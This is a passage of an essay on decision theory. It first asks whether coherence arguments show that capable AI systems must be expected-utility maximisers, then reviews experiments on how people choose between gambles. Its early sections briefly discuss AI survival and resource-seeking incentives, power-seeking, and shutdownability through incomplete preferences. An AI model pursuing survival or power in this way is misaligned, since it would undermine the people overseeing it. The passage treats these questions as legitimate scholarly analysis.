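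At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would take the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she pays the dollar.

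Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump, because it makes refusing safe at every step. Once she has refused the album, she will not take the album less a dollar, and once she has refused to pay $1, she will not pay $2.

Gustafsson discusses a policy of this kind, which he calls the Conservative Approach. He accepts that it would defeat his argument if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. By the fourth offer, the album is no longer available at full value, and her earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. She has no preference between her two remaining options, so he can't see what would be irrational about taking the album minus a dollar.

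Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but the exploitation argument is a prediction about machines. A capable machine would be a counterexample if it remembered the options it had turned down and stuck to the policy of never choosing anything it liked less than one of them. The policy would not leave it worse off by its own preferences. Some researchers want to build machines with preferential gaps because they might be easier to shut down. Thornley has the stronger argument about what machines must be like.

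### Trading towards complete preferences

John Wentworth once held that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be perfectly safe from exploitation, but he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that such an agent has an incentive to fill those gaps. Their example is two friends who share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for one with a different topping, which they accept only if both like the new topping better.

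| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the others.

John and David could sign a contract under which John stops vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 2 and John loses 1 from the first swap, and John gains 2 and David loses 1 from the second. If the swaps happen equally often, each friend gains 1 for every pair of swaps. If one swap would happen more often, they can draw lots over which vetoes to give up, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they then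 have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. If they give up both vetoes, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and a utility function can represent that ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their own argument. Friends who expect different offers may not agree on a contract. A more serious weakness is that David and John look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. If they knew while trading that an offer of pepperoni would follow, they could accept the anchovy and would need no contract. If they never looked ahead, they would see no reason to sign one. The argument still applies when a far-sighted designer, or a training process, shapes a short-sighted agent. That could well happen, since training adjusts a system according to its results. But the conclusion would then hold only for certain kinds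 of training, and a designer who wanted the gaps could try to preserve them.

David and John also illustrate how theorists now model incomplete preferences. The agent has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if they all agree. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a representation theorem of this kind, in which the family of utility functions is in general infinite. So an agent without complete preferences can still have a precise mathematical description. The paper also quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

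*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines what goes wrong when researchers assume completeness. Developers collect preference data by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that they can't compare the two. The paper shows that a fully rational agent with two utility functions can look error-prone when it is forced to choose in this way. The paper's claim that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start is stronger than this result supports, because data from forced choices may still be good enough for many purposes.

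### Continuity, and why a capable agent might stay exploitable

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects both premises, mostly for different reasons. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023), he argues against premise 1 by challenging continuity instead.

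Someone who would refuse any risk of death for $10, however small the risk, violates continuity. Suppose she already has the $10 and a 10% risk of death. She will pay a penny to remove the risk. She will also pay a penny to remove a risk of 1% or 0.01%, and the price never has to fall as the risk shrinks. This looks foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because her penny removes a risk of death. Gustafsson calls this pattern almost a money pump.

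Bales doubts that a capable AI would avoid paying a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small reduction in the chance of a terrible outcome. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay to make that suffering even slightly less likely. A swindler could not easily profit from this, because the AI would ask whether the swindler was lying and whether the money might do more good elsewhere. Bales thinks that modellers might reasonably assume continuity to keep their models simple, but that the risk of exploitation gives them no reason to believe a capable AI would satisfy it.

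Bales's case against premise 2 begins with company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards that vote by majority are therefore open to a money pump, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Bales admits that this is only suggestive. A board also has some protection that an AI might lack, because outsiders rarely control which proposals it votes on.

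He then weighs the benefits of being unexploitable against the effort and computation it requires. The benefits are small unless somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent against fraud, threats or better-informed investors. The effort spent on making an AI consistent could instead have gone into teaching it about the stock market. Exact maximisation also takes more computation than any agent has, unless the agent describes the world very coarsely.

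Another problem arises when an AI builds its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor has to drop one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse. This conflicts with Omohundro's expectation that a self-improving AI will both protect its present goals and repair its inconsistencies, because it can't do both when the inconsistency is in the goals.

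Bales concludes that exploitation probably pushes AI systems some way towards expected-utility maximisation, most strongly in situations they often face or where others are likely to take advantage of them. Grace (2021) defends a similarly modest claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The argument seems to support no more than this, and it leaves open how strong the push is compared with everything else that shapes a system.

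### What the conclusion would predict

Bales objects that even if a capable AI must maximise expected utility, we could predict nothing from that alone, because some utility function fits any behaviour if we may describe the outcomes as we like. For example, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for the apple still counts as a maximiser if the utility it assigns to each item depends on the time.

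The same freedom undermines premise 1. If the dean's victim values "contract A after three swaps" more than "contract A", she has bought what she wanted and nobody has exploited her. Gustafsson deals with this by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. But this rule depends on what it is reasonable to care about, and a machine might care about something unreasonable.

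Wentworth and Lorell later wrote *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* to clear up some of these confusions. It proves a result for a simplified world in which each action has one fixed result and the agent values only the state it ends in. In a comment, one reader complained that people switch between two claims. The first, that we can represent a system as a utility maximiser, is hard to dispute. The second, that the system will resemble one internally or will pursue resources in a way that should frighten us, needs a separate argument.

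Such an argument has to restrict the utility function. Bales considers a function that adds 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A maximiser of that function has a reason to survive and to collect resources. A maximiser whose goal was to win a single game this afternoon would have much less reason to do either. The prediction that an AI would do these things therefore comes mainly from the scope of its goal. Bales suggests that studying which goals AI systems are likely to acquire may be more useful than refining the formal model.

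Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the exploitation argument but assumes expected-utility maximisation to see what follows from it. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that without information about an agent's goals, we often can't rank its options by how much power they give. The idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

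### Agents as predictors

Theoretical neuroscience offers an alternative to the expected-utility model. Levine (2026) presents both in *Math for AI Safety* and writes that the serious drawback of the utility model is that it assumes unlimited computing power. The alternative treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make its predictions come true. The agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the agent prefers actions with low expected surprise.

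A creature whose goal distribution gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold has a surprise of 0.105 for warmth and 2.303 for cold. If wearing a coat makes warmth 95% likely, the expected surprise is 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.303 = 0.22. If warmth is only 40% likely without the coat, the expected surprise is 1.42, so the creature puts it on. An expected-utility maximiser with utilities of −0.105 for warmth and −2.303 for cold would also wear the coat. Levine shows that this translation works in general, since any bounded utility function over observations corresponds to a goal distribution.

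The predictor and the expected-utility maximiser value information differently. An expected-utility maximiser values information only for the better decisions it allows, so it would never give anything up to learn something that could not affect what it does. The predictor might, because it also gives weight to how much it expects its next observation to reveal about the world. This is wasteful by the maximiser's standard, but Levine presents it as a substitute that takes less computation than full planning, which no real agent could carry out. A capable agent with limited computing power might therefore do better by departing from expected-utility maximisation.

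A language model's initial training to predict text doesn't show that the finished system chooses its actions by minimising surprise. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which Levine cites as a reason to expect AI agents to resemble utility maximisers. He adds that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal, especially when it works in surroundings unlike those of its training. A developer therefore cannot tell from the reward function alone what the agent will maximise, or whether it will consistently maximise anything.

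## How people choose between gambles in experiments

Economists and psychologists have tested expected-utility theory on people since the early 1950s, mostly by asking them to choose between two simple gambles. Almost any single choice fits some utility function, so researchers look for pairs of choices that no single utility function can fit.

### Allais's two choices

Allais gave the prizes in his 1953 choices in francs, which textbooks usually replace with dollars.

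| | Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Second choice | C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| | D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The common answers are A and D. A makes the chooser a millionaire for certain, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose that someone who gives these answers has a utility function U. Choosing A over B means that

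U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.01 × U($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × U($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.01 × U($0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 × U($5m) + 0.90 × U($0) > 0.11 × U($1m) + 0.89 × U($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × U($0) leaves

0.10 × U($5m) + 0.01 × U($0) > 0.11 × U($1m).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are. Ordinary caution can't explain both choices, since a cautious maximiser would choose A and C and a bolder one B and D. The choices violate the independence axiom, because replacing a 0.89 chance of $1 million with a 0.89 chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D.

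The pattern also appears when people aren't told the probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to make two choices between prizes that depended on how much the Dow Jones index changed from one day's close to the next.

| | Option | Change below 30 | Change of 30 to 35 | Change above 35 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
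| First choice | F | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| | G | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Second choice | H | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| | J | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each choice, the two options pay the same if the change is below 30, so that column can't affect a maximiser's decision. In the other two columns, H pays the same as F, and J pays the same as G. A manager who prefers F to G should therefore prefer H to J, whatever she thinks the market will do. Yet 53% of the managers chose F and then J.

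Some of them may have answered carelessly. But if they all obeyed the axiom apart from occasional slips, the opposite violation, G and then H, should have been about as common. The percentages imply that only about 8% made it. Regret doesn't explain the pattern either, at least if regret means comparing what you got with what the other option would have paid, because those comparisons come out the same in both choices. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern among 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, and paid 10% of the students according to one of their choices.

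### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns beliefs. One urn holds equal numbers of red and green balls, and a second holds them in unknown proportions. You name a colour, draw a ball from one urn and win a prize if the colours match. People tend to prefer the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

Let r be someone's probability of drawing red from the second urn, so that her probability of green is 1 − r. Every bet offers the same prize, so a maximiser takes the one she thinks is more likely to win. In the first urn, each colour has probability 0.5. If she prefers that urn when betting on red, then 0.5 > r. If she also prefers it when betting on green, then 0.5 > 1 − r, so r > 0.5. No value of r satisfies both, so we cannot use Savage's method to infer her probabilities from her bets.

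People do not always avoid vague probabilities. Chip Heath and Tversky found in 1991 that people often preferred to bet on an event in a field they knew well rather than on a chance device with a matched probability, even though the device's probability was clear and the event's was vague. People's choices seem to depend on the source of the uncertainty as well as on how precisely anyone can measure it.

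### Kahneman and Tversky's problems

In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky reported how students and university staff answered hypothetical problems. Between 64 and 141 people answered each one. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and the median monthly income of an Israeli family was about 3,000 pounds.

| First option | Share | Second option | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
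| 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 95 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 95 |
| Lose 3,000 for certain | 8% | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% | 95 |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 86% | 45% chance of 6,000 | 14% | 66 |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 27% | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% | 66 |
| 5 for certain | 28% | 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 72% | 72 |
| Lose 5 for certain | 83% | 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 17% | 72 |

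The second problem is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the majority's answer to the first problem implies that U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000). Their answer to the second implies that 0.2 × U(4,000) > 0.25 × U(3,000). Multiplying this by four gives 0.8 × U(4,000) > U(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. The answers to the fourth and fifth problems conflict in the same way, though neither problem offers a certain win. The answers to the last two are odd but don't refute the theory, since a utility function with enough bends would fit both.

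Another pair of problems varied only the description. Kahneman and Tversky told 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choosing between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000, and 84% chose the certain 500. They told another 68 people to imagine receiving 2,000 pounds and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. In both versions the safe option leaves a person 1,500 pounds richer, and the gamble leaves her either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. A utility function defined over total wealth can't distinguish the two versions, while one defined over gains and losses can, but then the agent's preferences depend on the wording of the offer.

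People's choices also depended on the order in which chances arose. In a two-stage game, 141 people had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would take if they reached that stage, either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. Over the whole game, this is the same choice as the second problem in the table, between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. But 78% chose the 3,000, as though they were ignoring the first stage.

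### Valuing a gamble with prospect theory

Prospect theory makes two changes to the expected-utility formula. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. And it multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. In the 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman gave the value function as

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

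and the weighting function as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

In cumulative prospect theory, an exponent of 0.88 makes the value function slightly concave for gains, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The weighting function gives small chances of gain more weight than their probability and moderate and large chances less, so a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91.

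The first two problems in the table above show the effect of the weights. A gain of 3,000 has a value of 1,148, and a gain of 4,000 has a value of 1,478. A maximiser using these values as utilities would multiply them by the stated probabilities.

| Option | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.80 × 1,478 = 1,183 | 0.607 × 1,478 = 898 |
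| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.25 × 1,148 = 287 | 0.291 × 1,148 = 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.20 × 1,478 = 296 | 0.261 × 1,478 = 386 |

Given a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is only slightly curved takes the chance of 4,000. It also prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Prospect theory predicts the sure 3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, as most people chose in 1979. With a more sharply curved utility function, the maximiser would accept the sure 3,000, but would then also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. For losses, prospect theory's formula values a certain loss of 3,000 at −2,583 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000 at −2,225, so it also predicts the gamble that 92% of people took.

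When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version of prospect theory applies the weighting function w to cumulative probabilities. The weight of the best prize is w of the probability of winning it. The weight of each lesser prize is w of the probability of winning at least that much, minus w of the probability of winning more. In Allais's option B, the $5 million prize has a weight of w(0.10) = 0.186, and the $1 million prize has a weight of w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.725.

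These weights don't reproduce the common answer to Allais's first choice. With money in millions, v(1) is 1 and v(5) is 4.12, so option B is worth 0.186 × 4.12 + 0.725 = 1.49. The sure million is worth only 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose B. The value function is nearly straight, which makes five million worth about four times as much as one million, and this outweighs the loss of certainty. The formula does better on a version that Kahneman and Tversky used in 1979, in which the larger prize was 2,500 pounds and the smaller one 2,400.

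Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters of cumulative prospect theory from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles of up to $400 with lists of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The published parameters are the medians of the estimates for each student. Tversky and Kahneman were more confident in the general pattern, which 22 of the 25 students showed in full. The students tended to seek risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and to avoid it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. When the chance of a gain was at most 10%, they valued the gamble above its expected value 78% of the time, compared with 10% of the time when the chance was at least 50%. For losses, the figures were 20% and 87%. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only with an equal chance of winning at least $202.

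### Whether the findings held up

The 1979 results mostly held up when other researchers repeated the experiments on a larger sample, unlike many well-known results in psychology. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. When they pooled the countries, 94% of the problems replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems that prospect theory relies on.

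However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, counting each problem in each country separately. The new sample split almost evenly between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, whereas 65% of the original respondents had preferred the chance of 4,000. Many people still switched to the 3,000 when it was certain. The weakest finding was the reflection effect, the tendency for attitudes to risk to reverse between gains and losses, which replicated in 73% of the tests across problems and countries. The other five effects, including overweighting of small probabilities, replicated in every country.

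Ruggeri and colleagues checked how each person's answers fitted together across a pair of problems. Prospect theory could account for 91% of these pairs of answers and expected-utility theory for 44%. The 91% overstates how well prospect theory did, because the theory permits most of the possible answers. Two choices with two options each allow four pairs of answers. In a test like Allais's, expected-utility theory permits two of them and some version of prospect theory permits three, so someone tossing coins would fit prospect theory 75% of the time. The direction of the departures from expected utility is better evidence, since 47% of the pairs departed in the direction prospect theory predicts and only 9% in the opposite direction.

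Few people depart from expected utility at every opportunity. Out of 13 possible violations that fitted prospect theory, people most commonly made five. A formula fitted to the average answer can therefore misdescribe most individuals. The same person's answers also vary. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in a later session, the correlation between the students' two valuations averaged only 0.55.

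### Predicting choices on new problems

Researchers chose problems like Allais's because they thought expected-utility theory would fail on them. These problems are therefore good for refuting the theory but poor for measuring how often it goes wrong. To measure that, researchers have to test its predictions on problems they did not choose for this reason.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They paid participants according to one randomly selected gamble. They then used neural networks to search for the best theory of each kind, instead of testing only formulas economists had already proposed.

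To model expected-utility theory, the researchers used a neural network to convert amounts of money into utilities, then calculated each gamble's expected utility with the standard formula. The higher one gamble's expected utility was relative to the other's, the larger the predicted share of people choosing it. They trained the network on about 9,000 problems to bring the predicted shares as close as possible to the real ones, then tested it on about 1,000 new problems. For prospect theory, they added a second network that converted each probability into a decision weight. The least restricted model was a single network that could combine all the amounts and probabilities in both gambles in any way.

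| Model | What it can adjust | Problems where it picked the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The utility of each amount | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The same, and a weight for each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | A blend of two utility functions and two weighting functions, chosen by looking at both gambles | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent | Anything about both gambles | 84.81% |

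The best expected-utility model predicted the more popular option about four times in five, and prospect theory did less than one percentage point better. This measure is forgiving because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 95% one. The expected-utility model also used two ideas from prospect theory. It assigned utilities to the amounts won and lost in the gamble rather than to total wealth, and the network learned to treat gains and losses differently. Even so, the result qualifies the objection that expected-utility theory describes people badly, since a machine could use a fitted utility function to predict fairly well which of two stated gambles most people would prefer.

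The fit to people's choices improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other. Neither expected-utility theory nor the usual form of prospect theory allows this, since both value each gamble separately and then compare the totals. The same difficulty arose with the polite guest, whose liking for a slice of cake depended on the other slices. Models that allow this dependence can also produce circular preferences, but their better fit doesn't show that people have such preferences.

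Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories to find out what the unrestricted network had learned. The model has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight, and two probability-weighting functions, one that uses probabilities almost as stated and one that inflates small ones. The largest and smallest possible payoffs, and how widely the payoffs vary, best predict which utility function the model applies. If every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the model skips the valuation and uses a fixed, learned probability that people will pick the worse gamble. On this account, people sometimes behave like expected-utility maximisers and sometimes as prospect theory predicts, depending on the problem.

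People inflated small probabilities much less across this larger set of problems than in classic studies. The cumulative version of prospect theory beat the original on small datasets but did slightly worse on the large one. The researchers also tested 21 other well-known theories, and none predicted choices better than prospect theory.

### Theories built for prediction

One rival model, BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), starts from how people learn rather than from deviations from rationality. It assumes that people respond to expected values but also mentally simulate a few possible outcomes, and favour the option they are less likely to regret. They can therefore choose an option that usually pays a little more even if its expected value is lower.

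Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, compared BEAST with cumulative prospect theory on problems from a prediction contest. A model's score was the number of people you would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. On problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, BEAST scored about 15 and prospect theory about 7, even though prospect theory was designed for such problems and the researchers had fitted it to them. The contest's winning entry, a machine-learning system that used BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind it, scored about 24 on the full set of test problems. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20.

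Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST fell behind their best networks once the dataset was large enough. Plonsky and colleagues later reported that their combination of BEAST and machine learning outperforms deep-learning models on large datasets too. According to the 2025 journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the combination also works for kinds of experiment it was not trained on. A good psychological theory apparently still helps when data are plentiful, but the most useful one so far is BEAST, not expected utility or prospect theory.

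A larger model called Centaur covers much more than gambling. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it for their 2025 paper *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, including the data from Peterson's study and the prediction contest. The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants to test the model. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialised psychological models, including a version of prospect theory. Across the experiments, it assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice a participant actually made, against about 57% for the specialised models.

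Centaur also made good predictions when some details of the experiments changed. In one task participants travelled on magic carpets rather than the spaceships in the training data, and Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised model. But its predictions do little to explain those choices. Prospect theory describes choices using a few numbers, which an experiment can show to be wrong. Centaur has a language model's billions of parameters, and its accuracy doesn't show that people follow any rule it contains. Its main relevance to whether people maximise expected utility is that it shows how much predictable behaviour the simple formulas miss.

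### Gambles that nobody has written down

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments that list the amounts and probabilities for each option. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work these out themselves. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) tested choices of this kind in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*. Their 2,640 participants played the role of a supplier with two customers, each with some chance of buying, and chose which customer should get a promotion. Participants earned a fixed amount for each sale. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11% or customer B's from 5% to 10%.

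Each decision is a gamble that can produce zero, one or two sales. The chance of no sales is 0.89 × 0.95, or about 84.6%, if the promotion goes to A, and 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, if it goes to B. Half the participants saw these overall probabilities and half saw only the chances for each customer.

Hong and colleagues asked participants to choose which customer to promote to, and showed the overall probabilities to only one of two groups. Both groups tended to choose the customer whose chance of buying would increase more, which always gives more expected sales. When the increases were equal, they tended to choose the customer who was already more likely to buy, which makes total sales less variable. Participants could thus choose as though they cared about expected value and risk without calculating either. The formulas that best described the choices of the group without the overall probabilities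 used the size of the increase and the customer's chance of buying after the promotion. Showing the overall probabilities changed choices substantially, and a formula needed an added layer of prospect theory to describe them well. Seeing these probabilities did not lead participants to options with higher expected value.

This suggests that prospect theory partly describes how people respond to a gamble when someone has written it out for them. The experiments are weaker evidence about how a doctor or a general decides when she has to work out the possible outcomes herself, because she may never form the probabilities that the theory's weighting function is supposed to distort.

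### Experience and real stakes

Most classic experiments also give people no chance to learn. In the contest that Plonsky and colleagues ran, participants faced the same problem repeatedly and after a while began to see the results. Such feedback strongly affects choices, even when it contains no new information for someone who understood and believed the instructions. Plonsky and colleagues therefore question the common assumption in research on gambles that participants understand and believe what they are told. A person who doubts a stated 1% chance may appear to be distorting it. Tversky and Kahneman, however, thought people could spend a lifetime in competitive markets without learning to weight probabilities correctly. The money managers' answers support this view, as far as answers about hypothetical prizes can.

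The other obvious complaint is that the stakes are too low. Kahneman and Tversky's participants did not win or lose money based on their answers, and most laboratories can pay only small sums. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran an experiment in Beijing, where their budget could cover payments that were large relative to local incomes. In the high-paying condition, master's students earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. As Tversky and Kahneman report, the students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value, on average, so high stakes did not remove the overweighting of small chances. But the students showed little of the usual caution about likely gains. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this was because the students had to name a selling price, and people tend to ask more for a gamble than they would accept when choosing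 between it and cash.

Home insurance offers a test outside experiments, where people spend their own money and are not told the probabilities. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010), the economist Justin Sydnor studied 50,000 policies from one American insurer. Customers chose a deductible, the part of any loss that they would have to cover. Those who chose a deductible of $500 instead of $1,000 typically paid about $100 more a year to save $500 if they claimed. Fewer than 5% of them claimed in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average. Sydnor calculated that a concave utility function over wealth could explain this choice only if it made people implausibly afraid of larger risks.

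Overweighting a small chance of loss would explain the purchase better. But insurance records don't include what customers believed about the risk, and someone who thought she had a 20% chance of making a claim would consider $100 a fair price. Her utility function could be linear, and her only mistake could be overestimating how often houses flood. Researchers state the probabilities in their experiments to rule out this explanation, but doing so makes the choices less like the ones people usually face.

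## Whether departures from the theory are mistakes

If people's answers to Allais's choices are mistakes, they give engineers no reason to avoid expected-utility theory, just as people's errors in adding up bills are no reason to build calculators that make them. But if people have good reasons for their answers, a machine that always obeys the independence axiom will sometimes choose worse than they would.

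Even Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists behind prospect theory, leaned towards treating departures from expected-utility theory as mistakes. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) point out in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that the pair called the results of such departures "normatively unacceptable" in 1979. They expected people to correct the departures on noticing the inconsistency, but did not say how anyone would reason their way to the correction, as Savage had done for his own case.

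### How Savage changed his mind

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais put his two choices to Savage over lunch. Savage gave the common answers, A and D, which violate his own axioms. In the revised edition of his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) explains why he later changed one of those answers. He imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and prizes half as large as those in the usual textbook version.

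| | Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| | B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice | C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| | D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is 12 or higher, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so Savage's decision makes no difference. If it is one of the first 11, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. In both, he must decide whether to give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he would keep the $500,000, so he preferred A to B and, contrary to his first answer, C to D.

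Savage still felt drawn to D, but thought he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trivial. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio.

Dietrich and colleagues accept that this reasoning is coherent. But they note that Savage's preference for the sure $500,000 was a gut reaction to the new table, just as his first answers were to the original wording. Another person could see the same table, prefer the ten chances in eleven, and change A to B instead. The table shows that the two answers conflict but not which one is wrong, so an observer can't use it to correct other people's choices.

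Savage also conceded that anyone who kept both answers after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle behind the axiom. His defence therefore depends partly on what people do when they reflect. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argued that Savage's case for his axioms relied heavily on assumptions that experiments had refuted.

### Showing people the axioms beside their choices

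In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais's choices, showed them an argument against whichever answers they had given, and let them choose again. Violating the independence axiom remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the prizes were hypothetical, but researchers later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Those who had violated the axiom read Savage's case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for violating it. Of the 60 violators, 32 began to obey the axiom, but 33 of the other 87 began to violate it, so the overall rate of violation stayed at about 41%. Both arguments persuaded people, so an experiment that presented only Savage's would exaggerate support for the axiom.

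In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people want to follow the axioms, without arguing for either side. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six axioms as pictured rules about coloured circles, which stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and their decision could affect their pay. They did the same for the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". On average, about 85% accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted each opposite.

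Participants then chose between gambles that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it as often as those who had not. Whenever participants broke an axiom they had accepted, the researchers showed them the axiom and their choices side by side. The participants could then change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or do neither.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both alone |
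|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that people often regard their violations as mistakes. This is a reasonable reading for the six axioms together, but the evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom at issue in Allais's choices. In the online experiment, the 500 participants were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence itself. Some were probably deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while those who scored above average did each about equally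 often.

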